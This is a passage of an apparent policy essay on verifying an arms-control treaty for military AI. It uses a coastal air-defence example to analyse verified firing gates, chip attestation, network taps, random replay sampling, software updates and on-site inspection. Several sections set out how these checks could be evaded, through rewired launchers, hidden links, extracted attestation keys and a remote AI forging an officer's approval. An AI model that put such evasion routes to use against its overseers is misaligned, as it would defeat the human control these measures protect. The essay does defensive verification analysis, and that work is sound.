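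A smaller gate is also easier to verify. The first proof of seL4 took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of code, and Heiser notes that the effort grows with the square of the specification's length. By that rule, a gate with a specification a twentieth as long as seL4's would take 1/400 of the effort, or one to two person-weeks, although the real figure would be higher because some of the work doesn't shrink with the specification. Heiser also reports early signs that automatic tools can verify components of fewer than 500 lines when seL4 keeps them separate.

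AI is reducing the effort further. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* describes a system that combines language models with conventional proof tools and proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark based on seL4. Such systems would make a verified gate easier to build, but the definition for a large model would still be missing.

A proof of the gate, like the proof about the toy network, would not show that the radar's data were correct. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) includes a keynote by Anjana Rajan on the broader problem that a whole system may be unpredictable even when every component behaves as proven.

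### Limited control and limited ability

Harack and colleagues describe four ways to verify claims about AI-enabled weapons, two of which don't require judging the model. In one, the prover shows that the AI has no access to certain hardware functions, such as firing. The prover reveals the design to an agent of the verifier, perhaps from a neutral country, who may also have to examine the equipment. The agent would have to repeat the check in some form for every device of that type, which on the coast means 50 sites and 200 launchers.

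Harack and colleagues object that the inspection would probably expose unrelated secrets, that the prover could change the hardware afterwards, and that a remote automated system could send the missing signal to fire. They add that depending on a remote signal would still limit a weapon, because it would have to stay in contact. This limit matters for a drone whose radio link an enemy can jam, but less for a coastal launcher, which can receive its orders through a buried cable.

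The other way is to prove that the device cannot perform the prohibited action, for example because it has too little computing power, memory, internal bandwidth or electricity for full autonomy. Mittelsteadt suggests that inspectors could start by looking for specialised AI chips. Ordinary processors can also run AI, though usually more slowly, so Mittelsteadt treats this search as a first step and argues that a system too slow for combat may not matter much.

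That argument suits a drone better than a command computer. Suppose a general-purpose model has 7 billion weights, each stored in one byte, and the computer must read all of them to produce each token. If it can read one gigabyte per second, a token takes seven seconds and a 500-token raid plan takes about an hour. The model would be too slow to help against a missile two minutes away but fast enough to plan next week's raid, so a speed limit strict enough to prevent attack planning would also cripple the defence. A limit on memory is better, because a computer with 64 megabytes of memory and storage could easily hold a small tracking network but could not hold the general-purpose model.

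Harack and colleagues think both approaches are technically possible but doubt that states would tolerate them, because an enemy could use almost any detail of a weapon's design against it. For example, an attacker who knew the gate's speed threshold would know how slowly to fly its drones.

### Ways round the gate

A remote system could send the launchers an order that the site's own model cannot send. If the order has to pass through the gate, it can only produce a permitted shot. But a second path, such as a maintenance socket or a hidden radio, could bypass the gate, so inspectors would have to account for every wire into all 200 launchers. A remote AI could also forge the officer's approval if it had the signing key, so the key should be in a device that works only when someone presses a button on it.

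People can pass on the model's advice themselves. If the model picks out a fuel depot, an officer can read its coordinates to a bomber base over the telephone in ten seconds, and there is no cable for inspectors to find. A gate works against actions that need machine speed, but a strike on a fixed target can wait for a telephone call. Tracing a command to a human console has a similar weakness, since it shows that somebody pressed the button but not that they used any judgement. An officer who approves 40 proposals in a row, at two seconds each, adds very little to the model's decision.

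Radar tracks are valuable to a strike force even if the launchers never fire. The coastal radars can see aircraft climbing from the neighbour's airfields, so the prover could time a raid for when most of the neighbour's fighters had landed to refuel. If each track takes 50 bytes and the radar updates 100 tracks every second, sending them all takes only 40 kilobits per second, which a dial-up modem could carry, so inspectors could not rely on unusual traffic to reveal a leak. Since the sites share their tracks, one undeclared link at one site would give the strike force the tracks from all 50.

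The prover could install a filter that removes any track more than 100 km from its coast before a site shares it. Strike planners could no longer use that link to watch the neighbour's airfields. But an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second takes 200 seconds to cover the 50 km between the neighbour's shore and the filter's limit, so the other sites would lose that much shared warning.

Shared software can also carry abilities from one force to another. If the prover improves its model by training it on years of coastal exercises, it can copy the improved model to a bomber base, where the coastal gate has no effect. Abilities can also spread from strike units to coastal sites. If both use the same command software, an update that adds a function for attacking ships for the strike units would also add it at every coastal site, and the prover would only need to bypass the gate to use it.

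The quickest way to bypass the gate is to rewire the launcher. If a technician connected the command computer directly to the firing circuit, fingerprints could still show that the gate's program had not changed, but the program would be irrelevant. At one hour per launcher, 20 crews could convert all 200 in ten hours, while the neighbour needs 20 days to respond. Harack and colleagues suggest that reinspection, whistleblowers, intelligence or captured wreckage could reveal such changes, but none is likely to do so in time.

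The prover could slow the conversion by building part of the check into the missiles, so that each igniter works only after it receives a signed permission from the gate. Crews would then have to open all 1,600 canisters. If each canister took eight hours, 20 crews working around the clock would need about 27 days, and the neighbour would have to notice within the first six days to be ready in time.

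## Proving which software is running, and tracking updates

The coastal gate protects the neighbour only while it runs the program that inspectors approved. An operator can replace that program in minutes and restore it before the next visit. Mittelsteadt suggests fingerprinting the approved code so that inspectors can compare it with the code they find later. But they also need a fingerprint they can trust from a computer that belongs to the state they are checking. The usual method is attestation, in which a chip in the computer signs a record of what the computer has loaded.

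### How attestation works

Suppose that inspectors have approved the gate's program and a small tracking model. Attestation then takes five steps:

| Step | What happens | What the neighbour has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint | Both governments compute a fingerprint of each approved file | These are the files that inspectors tested, and nobody can make a different file with the same fingerprint |
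| Store a key | The manufacturer puts a secret signing key in a chip, and inspectors record the public key that matches it | Nobody kept a copy of the secret key or can extract it from the chip |
| Measure | As the computer starts, each program takes the fingerprint of the next one before running it | The first program and the chip that runs it |
| Sign | The neighbour sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the fingerprints | The number is unpredictable and reached the right computer |
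| Compare | The neighbour checks the signature and looks for the fingerprints on the approved list | The approved list is correct |

The mathematics of the fingerprint is the most reliable part. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit fingerprint. If the prover alters a single weight in the model, about half of those bits change. The chance that a given altered file happens to have the same fingerprint as the original is 1 in 2²⁵⁶, or about 1 in 10⁷⁷.

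The fingerprint has to cover more than the weights, because a general-purpose model could sort radar tracks under one set of instructions and plan raids under another. Harack and colleagues suggest that a prover declare an "inference plan", which can include the model's fingerprint, the hardware it will run on and the uses allowed. For the coastal deployment, the plan should also contain the instructions and the list of tools the model can call.

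The random number in each challenge prevents the prover from reusing an old answer. The prover could still forward the challenge to a computer running the declared software while a different one controls the launchers. Inspectors would therefore have to seal the computer that controls the launchers and trace its cables.

The first program to run must also be trustworthy, because a malicious one could report approved fingerprints for any software. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes relying on secure boot, which makes a chip refuse to start system software without an approved signature. The chip's maker normally approves the software, so rival governments would have to transfer that power to someone else. If they don't trust the maker's list of correct fingerprints either, the paper suggests that they produce one together by simulating a compliant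 start-up on a computer that keeps the prover's code secret.

An attestation describes what the computer loaded, and the prover might change the software afterwards. One safeguard is a counter in the chip that rises whenever the computer runs without approved system software. Another is to send challenges at random times and demand quick answers. Mittelsteadt also proposed monitoring the faint radiation a running computer gives off, since different code produces different patterns. Harack and colleagues are unsure whether this would work on a weapon whose owner was trying to deceive the inspectors.

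Even a perfect attestation would only identify the software on one computer. Inspectors would still have to test what the model can do and search for undeclared computers.

Attestation also cannot meet Nitze's standard by itself. If every site answered a challenge every ten minutes, the neighbour would learn almost at once that the prover had replaced the program in all the gates, but it would still need 20 days to respond. The regular challenges would, however, prevent the prover from secretly converting the sites months ahead and waiting for a good moment to attack.

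### When the prover owns the hardware

Companies mostly use attestation to protect data on rented computers, and they worry mainly about hackers and dishonest staff. A prover, however, can take its own computer to a laboratory. In 2025 several academic teams showed that people with physical access to a server could defeat the protections in widely used processors with equipment costing about $1,000 or less. In some cases the teams extracted the keys that sign attestations. A prover with such a key could sign a false attestation on any computer. The chipmakers replied that they had not designed these protections to withstand such physical attacks.

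A chip may also be compromised before it reaches the site. A 2026 survey, cited by Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), found that no single technique gives enough assurance of a chip's integrity against a highly capable adversary. The owner usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after manufacture. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million advanced AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), remote attestation good enough for governance still requires research and development.

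The coastal gates are easier to verify because each one needs only a slow, simple computer. For the 50 sites, the prover could build 100 gate computers to an open design and let inspectors choose 50 to take apart. If the prover had tampered with ten of the 100, the chance that all ten would escape selection is about 0.06%. If it had tampered with only one, the chance is 50%, but that gate would control only about four launchers. The inspectors would also have to recognise the tampering, and researchers have demonstrated changes to a chip's chemistry that are almost impossible to find even with an electron microscope.

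### Data centres: logs that the prover cannot rewrite

In a data centre, inspectors can monitor the cables instead of relying on the AI chips to report on themselves. Suppose the coastal sites share a military data centre where a general-purpose model schedules maintenance and studies past radar tracks. The prover declares that nobody uses it to plan strikes. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, describes a way to check such a claim:

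1. Devices called network taps copy all the data that enters or leaves a group of computers. They send the neighbour only fingerprints of the data.
2. The prover keeps the data and a list of what each part of it was.
3. The neighbour later picks some of the fingerprints at random.
4. The prover feeds the matching data into a separate, closed set of computers in its own building. They check the data against the fingerprints and run the model again on the same inputs.
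5. If the outputs match, software examines them for prohibited uses. Only a short verdict leaves the building.

The neighbour already has the fingerprints when it chooses which runs to check, so if the prover then alters a record, the record won't match its fingerprint. The prover also fails the check if it has lost the record.

The working draft assumes that rival governments will never trust the same complex chip. The prover, the neighbour and a third party would each supply computers for the replay, and the system would release a verdict only if their results matched. Cankaya and colleagues apply a similar principle to the taps, using a passive splitter in the optical fibre to give the prover a copy of everything the tap sends out. The prover can then confirm that the neighbour receives only fingerprints.

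An honest replay can still give a different answer. AI chips round off numbers as they add them, and the order of addition can depend on how many requests the chip is handling at once. A tiny difference may eventually change a word. *DiFR* (2025) describes a method that repeats a run with the same random numbers, and it detected even subtle changes in the model's setup. The paper did not test speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model by having it check several guessed words at once. The working draft describes an exact replay of a model with four billion weights, which required a record of details such as the number of requests in each batch.

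### How many prohibited runs a sample will catch

Suppose that the data centre logs a million runs a month and the neighbour replays 0.1% of them, or 1,000. If *n* runs were prohibited, the chance of replaying at least one is:

1 − 0.999ⁿ

The neighbour must also recognise a prohibited run when it sees one. The last column shows the chance of a detection if the screening software misses half of them:

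| Prohibited runs in the month | Chance of replaying at least one | Chance of detection if the software misses half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 100 | 10% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 78% |

Cankaya and colleagues point out that the number of random checks needed to detect a given rate of misreporting does not depend on how much data the centre handles. They calculate that 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of detecting misreporting that affects 0.1% of records.

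Violations of a treaty on strike planning could occur at much lower rates. A staff that planned one raid a day would have only about a 31% chance of being caught in a year, even with perfect screening software. To have a 95% chance of catching a single decisive raid plan, the neighbour would have to replay 95% of all runs. Random replay can therefore help detect a large planning operation, but it is almost useless for catching one plan made the night before a war.

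The prover could also try to leave a run out of the log. The design by Cankaya and colleagues aims to make it infeasible to send the results of an undeclared run out secretly through the monitored cables, though it does not stop the run itself. That would seriously hinder someone stealing a newly trained model, which may fill many gigabytes, but a 500-token raid plan fits on a sheet of paper that an officer could take out of the facility in a pocket. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) similarly concludes that verifying whether someone is creating a new AI is much easier than verifying whether an existing one is doing dangerous work.

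### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work, by which they mean the use of thousands of advanced chips for several months:

| Layer | Possible evidence of cheating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of what the chips ran | The owner may be able to break or bypass them |
| Network taps | Data that do not fit the declared work | The fastest links are hard to tap, and nobody has fully solved the analysis |
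| Power meters and other sensors | More electricity or computing than the declared work needs | The readings are imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | A small, loyal group may keep the secret |
| Interviews | Answers that contradict each other | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, spies, hacked files | Other countries may be unable to check the evidence |

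The layers can support each other. To defeat the chips' security features, a prover might need engineers to find a flaw and technicians to exploit it, and any of them might reveal the scheme. This helps less if a military programme employs only a few carefully vetted people.

Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start soonest because they need no new technology. Baker and colleagues expect provers to be able to get around the technical layers until research advances substantially. They also accept that measurements from outside the chips will miss some small violations. A model with 7 billion weights can run on one computer, so the neighbour would learn more from the six layers about whether the prover was training a large new military model than about whether an existing one had planned a raid.

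Harack and colleagues estimate that a crash programme could provide politically workable checks at a few important data centres in about a year. They estimate that a more robust system covering more computing would take one to three years of intense work. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could take less than two years to design and test one kind of monitoring processor that would attach to existing AI chips.

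Work published in 2026 is still mostly designs and early experiments. Cankaya and colleagues have designed a tap but not built one, and they expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The working draft reports research on tapping fast optical links and early trials of wiping a computer's memory by filling it with random data so that no hidden program can remain. IFP, an American think tank, has recommended that the US government and industry form a consortium to build and deploy prototypes.

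### Weapons that carry their own model

Suppose the prover adds 500 interceptor drones to the coastal sites, each with its own model. Drones are harder to monitor than a data centre, where guards and cameras can protect the monitoring equipment, because a drone may fly out of radio contact and its wreckage may fall into enemy hands. In addition to restrictions on what the model can control or the computer can do, Harack and colleagues consider two approaches: proving that an approved model is in the drone, and proving that the prover used the drone as agreed.

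The drone's hardware could display a fingerprint of the model it has loaded, as proof of which model is there. This would use routine technology such as fingerprints and digital signatures, except for the display itself, which inspectors would have to be able to trust on a rival's weapon. A model stored unencrypted on the drone could also be stolen. Harack and colleagues therefore suggest loading the model in a facility that both sides have checked. The drone would then encrypt the model with its own secret key. Inspectors would record a fingerprint of the encrypted copy and could compare it later, perhaps even on wreckage, without seeing the model. Harack and colleagues know of nobody who has built the necessary hardware or facilities, and they think that doing so might take several years even on optimistic assumptions.

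Licensing would go further by letting the drone's chip run a model only with a valid licence for that model and that chip. Inspectors could test the model before the licence was issued. Harack and colleagues say that reliable licensing systems for chips do not exist yet.

The most speculative option is to bind a model permanently to one device. In one version, the chip sits in an enclosure whose tiny physical irregularities serve as the secret key, so opening the enclosure destroys the key. Once the model is installed, the drone blows internal fuses to prevent anyone from loading another. But heat or vibration might deform the enclosure and disable a drone that no one has tampered with. The prover also couldn't update the model.

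To help prove proper use, a chip could enforce simple rules, much as consumer satellite-navigation receivers must shut down above certain speeds or altitudes to prevent their use in missiles. A rule such as "never help to attack a ship" is much harder to build into a chip. The checks would also slow the computer and give the prover a copy of the tests to study. Few armed forces would accept a weapon that might switch itself off in battle.

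Marc Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed delayed logs in 2013. Each weapon would record its actions, and the prover would release fingerprints of the records long before the records themselves. It could combine a day's records from every drone into a single fingerprint to conceal how many drones it had. After a war, or after an agreed number of years, a neutral body could check the records against the fingerprints.

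Harack and colleagues say that delayed logs need no speculative technology and probably only minor changes to how armed forces handle data. There is currently no way for a computer to judge from the records whether an attack was lawful without showing them to anyone. The fingerprints also cannot show that the original records were true. If the drone's software had recorded a ship as an aircraft, the false entry would still match its fingerprint. Delayed logs might discourage a commander who feared later exposure, but the neighbour would get no warning of an attack from them.

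### Locks that someone else controls

Licensing has a large advantage over attestation because it could stop the prover from running an unapproved model, instead of only reporting the change. But whoever issues the licences could also withhold them just before an attack and leave the coast undefended.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, shows how strongly a defence ministry may object to outside influence on its software. Anthropic asked the government to promise not to use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals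 court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026).

The appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

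This dispute was with a supplier and did not involve a treaty. Still, a government that objects to a domestic company's influence would hardly let a rival state switch off its air defences.

Baker and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the neighbour can see licences but not veto them. A few chips belonging to the prover would issue every licence, and the neighbour would monitor all communication with those chips. The neighbour would learn whenever the prover authorised new software, but couldn't disable the coastal defences by refusing a request. The prover would have to keep spare licensing chips somewhere secure, in case someone sabotaged the others.

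### Updates

Armed forces update their software often, and lives can depend on how quickly they do it. In February 1991, an American Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile because a timing error had grown over about 100 hours of continuous operation. The missile killed 28 American soldiers. The US Army had released corrected software nine days earlier, but it reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

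The prover can make a weapon non-compliant after inspectors have checked it, which Harack and colleagues call the "software update problem." The two governments could deal with this on the coast in three ways.

The parties could freeze all the software, so that the approved fingerprints never change and any difference is a violation. But an enemy that found a way to fool the radar could use it for as long as the treaty lasted, and hackers could keep exploiting any flaw they found. A prover that took its defence seriously would probably refuse a freeze, or secretly break it in an emergency.

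Inspectors could approve every release. If the prover issued 24 updates a year and each review took two weeks, the time allowed for elicitation in the earlier test procedure, the sites would spend 336 days of the year waiting for an update. Reviews could also reveal weaknesses before the prover had fixed them. For example, if an update helped the radar detect drones below 30 metres, the neighbour would have two weeks to fly drones below that height before the update was installed.

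The most workable rule is to freeze the gate and allow changes only outside it. The prover could then update the tracking model, the radar displays and most of the command software immediately. Before each change, it would send the neighbour the new file's fingerprint, which would give the notice the model clause requires without revealing what had changed. It would also keep a copy of the file, and inspectors could later choose which copies to test. If they tested six of the year's 24 releases, they would have a 25% chance of choosing any particular one.

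Under this rule the neighbour gives up most of its control over the model. The prover could install a general-purpose model that plans raids, and inspectors might not test it for months. The proposed eighth article, which bans models that can plan strikes, would therefore be weak. The gate would still block firing at a harbour or a ship, provided its information about the target was true.

The frozen part therefore has to include more than the gate's four conditions. The second, older radar should also keep its approved software, because otherwise the prover could make both radars report a ship as an aircraft. The officer's console, the launcher's firing circuit and the transmitter that guides the missile should keep their approved software too.

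The gate will need changes eventually, for instance if attackers start using drones that fly slower than its speed threshold. Each government could hold a signing key, and the gate would accept a new program only if both had signed it. Inspectors could review a change to one of the four conditions much faster than they could review a new AI model. Each version should have a higher number than the last, and the gate should reject any version numbered lower than the installed one, so that the prover can't reinstall an old version with a known flaw.

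Under this arrangement, the neighbour can veto changes to the gate but cannot switch it off. If the neighbour refused to sign a change, the existing program would keep running, and the prover would have to stop the slow drones some other way.

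## Inspecting sites without exposing military secrets

Attestation can show the neighbour what a computer has loaded, but inspectors have to go to the coast to confirm that this computer controls the launchers and that no other cable reaches them. They will also see how thick the shelters are, how many officers are on duty and which areas the radars don't cover. So even a prover that is keeping the treaty may have good reasons to keep them out.

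### Why a complying state may refuse inspectors

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models this problem, the transparency-security tradeoff, mathematically. In the model, a deal must meet two requirements. The transparency requirement is that the verifier is likely enough to detect cheating that the prover doesn't try it. The security requirement is that the verifier doesn't learn so much that it would rather attack or build up its own arms than keep the deal.

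If we ignore the discount for later payoffs, the prover has no reason to cheat in secret as long as:

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and *τ* is the chance that the verifier detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *G* is what the prover gains by arming, *k* is the cost of trying, and *S* is the reward for compliance that it loses once the cheating is known. Suppose *G* is 60, *k* is 1 and *S* is 20. The verifier then needs a detection rate of about 17% if an attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding in each period, and about 79% if that chance is 30%. A system that the prover can convert quickly therefore needs much more intrusive inspection.

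The security requirement puts an upper limit on *τ*. If inspectors could reach a detection rate of 50% before they learned too much, a deal would be possible with the slower prover but not with the faster one. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only whether a side was complying, the two sides could always make a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat.

How much access inspectors can have depends largely on which other secrets are kept at the same site. Scher and Thiergart recommend building AI data centres away from sensitive military sites for this reason. The prover could move the data centre that its coastal sites share, but an air-defence radar has to stay on the coast.

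In Coe and Vaynman's most striking case, Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It went on obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use what inspectors saw to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction left other governments unsure that the programmes had ended, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits on German arms without inspections.

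Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in the settings they studied account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. The tradeoff came up in these races, but other causes may also have sustained them.

### One inspection from declaration to report

At each step of a visit to a coastal site, the two governments have to choose between more assurance for the neighbour and less exposure for the prover:

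| Step | For more assurance | For less exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The prover hands over full lists of equipment, cables and software for all 50 sites | The prover hands over a fingerprint of each site's list and reveals only the list for the chosen site |
| Choice of site | Inspectors go wherever they are suspicious | The two sides draw a site at random |
| Notice | Two hours | Two days, so that crews can cover secret equipment |
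| Sealing | Seals and cameras stay after the visit | Inspectors remove them when they leave |
| Tracing connections | Inspectors follow every cable on the site | Inspectors follow only cables into the gate, officer's console, launchers and guidance transmitter |
| Fingerprint checks | Inspectors copy the gate's memory and take it home | The gate's computer returns only a signed fingerprint |
| Report | Photographs and measurements | One of three agreed answers: compliant, in violation or unresolved |

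A fingerprint commits the prover to a list without revealing it, but the prover should add a long random number to each list before fingerprinting it. Otherwise the neighbour could guess the contents of a short list and test the guess against the fingerprint.

The draw can work in a similar way. Each government picks a number from 1 to 50, gives the other a fingerprint of it (again with a random number added), and then reveals the number it picked. They add the two numbers and subtract 50 if the total is above 50. Neither side can steer the result, so the neighbour can't keep returning to the site with the newest radar. But a purely random draw would also prevent the neighbour from acting on a good tip about a particular site, so the treaty could let it choose a few of the sites each year.

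New START, the 2010 treaty on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, offers a precedent for the notice period. According to *New START ABA*, an article-by-article analysis of the treaty, a team of at most ten inspectors flew to an agreed airport and, within four hours of landing, named the base they wanted to see. The host then had one hour to stop missiles from leaving the base and 24 hours to bring the team there.

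An hour is too little time to hide many missiles but more than enough to reinstall an approved program. Inspectors on the coast would therefore also need to check the counter in each gate's chip for signs of an earlier program change.

New START also limited searches by letting inspectors look only into containers and buildings large enough to hold a missile or other treaty-limited item. That rule would not help inspectors find a hidden radio the size of a coin. On the coast, the inspectors would do better to examine a few parts very closely, such as the gate and the firing circuits, and leave most of the site alone.

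The host also worries about the equipment inspectors bring. Under New START, the host could examine this equipment at the airport, and only the host could operate cameras. For the seals on the coast, inspectors could bring two of each and let the host choose one to take apart. If one of the two contained a microphone, the host would have a 50% chance of finding it, and if both did, it would certainly find one.

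New START also let inspectors choose another base, without using up a visit, if fewer than half of a base's deployed land-based missiles were present. The same rule in the coastal treaty would stop the prover from sending converted launchers away "for repair". New START let a host exempt a base temporarily too, for instance while it supported military operations. The coastal treaty should strictly limit this exemption, because the prover would be most likely to claim it in a crisis, when the neighbour would most want to inspect.

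Both sides recorded measurements in a joint report, and if a question remained open, the host photographed the object and attached the picture. Inspectors needed the host's consent to make public what they had learned. They could still tell their own government, so the prover should assume that anything inspectors see will reach the neighbour's war planners.

### How many launchers to inspect

Suppose the prover has converted 10 of its 200 launchers and the inspectors choose 20 at random. The chance that they miss all ten is:

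(180 × 179 × … × 171) ÷ (200 × 199 × … × 191) ≈ 0.34

They therefore have about a 66% chance of finding at least one. If the prover leaves the ten in place and the inspectors make three independent draws, the chance of missing them every time is 0.34³, or about 4%, so the chance of finding at least one rises to about 96%.

These figures depend on choosing launchers individually, which would take the inspectors to about 17 of the 50 sites in each round. Visiting five sites and checking all four launchers at each would be easier, but a clever prover would then put the converted launchers together. If they were all at three sites, the inspectors would have only a 28% chance of finding one in a single round and a 62% chance over three rounds.

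The inspectors must also recognise a converted launcher when they see it. If they miss half of the converted launchers they inspect, a round of 20 launchers chosen individually gives them about a 40% chance of finding at least one, instead of 66%. If the conversion is entirely in software, they won't find it by looking, even if they visit all 200 launchers. So each visit has to include the fingerprint checks and cable tracing, which take much longer than looking at a launch tube.

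Governments have rarely used calculations to set the number of inspections. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit suspicious sites, and they could have used those visits to spy. Daley describes both numbers as political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

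### What past inspectors could and couldn't do

The most intrusive arrangement was at Votkinsk, the Soviet factory that assembled the permitted SS-25 and had previously assembled the banned SS-20. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* reproduces an official history of the arrangement. Up to 30 American inspectors lived beside the factory from July 1988. They could watch its gates day and night for up to 13 years and patrol its perimeter, but they could not enter the factory.

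The inspectors could weigh, measure and scan any railcar big enough to hold a banned missile. The scan could help distinguish an SS-20 from an SS-25 by the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 metres on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25. Eight times a year, they could also have a canister opened. Soviet inspectors had similar rights at a rocket-motor plant in Utah.

The scanner, called CargoScan, caused a serious dispute in March 1990. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Soviet officials objected to its X-ray safety procedures and to the storage of its magnetic tapes. They held one missile at the American compound for more than a week without letting the inspectors scan it, and on 9 March that missile and two others left without being scanned, although the inspectors did get the first canister opened. US Secretary of State James Baker protested, experts from both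 sides spent five days at the factory, and scanning began by the end of the month under revised procedures. The inspectors had needed the host's cooperation to scan missiles even though the treaty gave them the right to do so.

Portal monitoring worked at Votkinsk because every new missile had to leave by rail and was too large to hide. The prover on the coast could accept the same arrangement at its interceptor factory, but monitors at the exits could miss an AI model, which can be sent over a network cable or carried out on a pocket-sized drive.

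New START relied on visits instead. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* gives the yearly quota as 18 visits, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at places that held only non-deployed ones. The two governments halted inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic. The United States tried to restart them in 2022, but Russia refused and then suspended the treaty in February 2023, according to NTI. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no replacement.

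The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) works on a much larger scale. In 2024 it made more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 nuclear sites and other locations. It also uses cameras and seals that stay in place between visits. Under its "complementary access" procedure, inspectors can enter a location within 24 hours, sometimes with as little as two hours' notice. World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018* counts 183 such visits that year.

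On paper, the Chemical Weapons Convention has the most far-reaching inspection rules, because any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member's territory. No member has done so since the treaty took effect in 1997, according to the *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) from the OPCW, which runs the inspections. Members have instead asked for improvised missions, in Syria and elsewhere. Preparations are also incomplete, as 51 member states had not named an airport or other entry point for inspectors, and 107 had not said which radio frequencies inspectors could use.

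Most arms control has involved much less inspection. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues) examined 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. States concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

### How inspecting AI would differ

In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a study from a research event in April 2026, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari used the same Uppsala University database to examine 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. In treaties between two parties, the parties inspected each other in 95% of cases. In treaties with more than two parties, an international body carried out the inspections in 47% of cases. International inspectors used remote monitoring, such as permanent cameras, at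 eight to nine times the rate of inspectors sent by a rival state.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues give three reasons why experience with earlier weapons may not carry over to AI:

- **Dual use.** The same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors must judge whether an ability is dangerous, whereas a chemical inspector can test for a banned substance.
- **Staff.** IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also limits inspectors to seven years' service, which drives experienced people out.
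- **Speed.** The chemical inspection rules of 1997 still largely work, but AI changes substantially every 6 to 24 months.

In the coastal case, inspectors would face all three problems if they tried to judge the general-purpose model, but the problems matter less for the gate. The gate's rule is short and fixed, so inspectors don't have to judge whether an ability is dangerous, engineers without experience of advanced AI can check the rule, and the procedure can stay the same for years.

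Andersson Sundén and colleagues would make continuous monitoring of computing the main safeguard, with visits as a backstop. They would also have unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, because states rarely make a formal challenge when a great power backs the suspected cheat. In a treaty between two rivals, the prover's rival would be more willing to accuse it, but an accusation could still harm the accuser. Coe and Vaynman note that disclosing evidence of cheating can make future cheating harder to detect, for instance by exposing a spy. An automatic trigger would avoid that, though the prover might set one off on purpose to use up the inspectors' time.

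### Covers, barriers and comparisons

The simplest way to reduce exposure is managed access, in which inspectors work under agreed limits and the host covers or removes unrelated secrets. New START let the host drape a missile's warheads as long as the inspectors could count them. On the coast, crews could cover radar screens and equipment racks but leave the gate, the console and the firing circuits in view. The inspectors might then choose any two of 20 covers to lift. If one cover hid an illegal transmitter, they would have a 10% chance of finding it on each visit.

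Managed access requires little trust in technology, since both sides can see what is covered. But the prover has to guess what an expert could infer from the uncovered parts. Daley warns that better AI analysis will make it easier both to detect cheating and to infer things about unrelated secrets. For instance, the thickness of a power cable in a photograph might indicate how strong a radar is.

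An information barrier goes further by measuring the secret object itself and showing only an agreed answer. On the coast, it might be an X-ray scanner that shows a green light if the missile in a canister has the interceptor's shape. Both governments have to trust the device completely, but the prover fears that it stores the image, and the neighbour fears that it shows green whatever is inside. Engineers have worked on such devices for years, but *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) reports that a version both sides could trust has proved difficult to build.

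Philippe and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by never recording the secret. Their method is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. It compares a suspect warhead with one that both sides accept as genuine:

1. The owner privately works out how many neutrons pass through a genuine warhead at each point. The detectors contain droplets that turn into bubbles when neutrons hit them.
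2. The owner exposes each detector beforehand, so that it already holds the complement of the expected reading. If a genuine warhead would produce 700 bubbles at some point and the agreed total is 1,200, that detector starts with 500.
3. The inspector decides at random which set of detectors goes behind which warhead.
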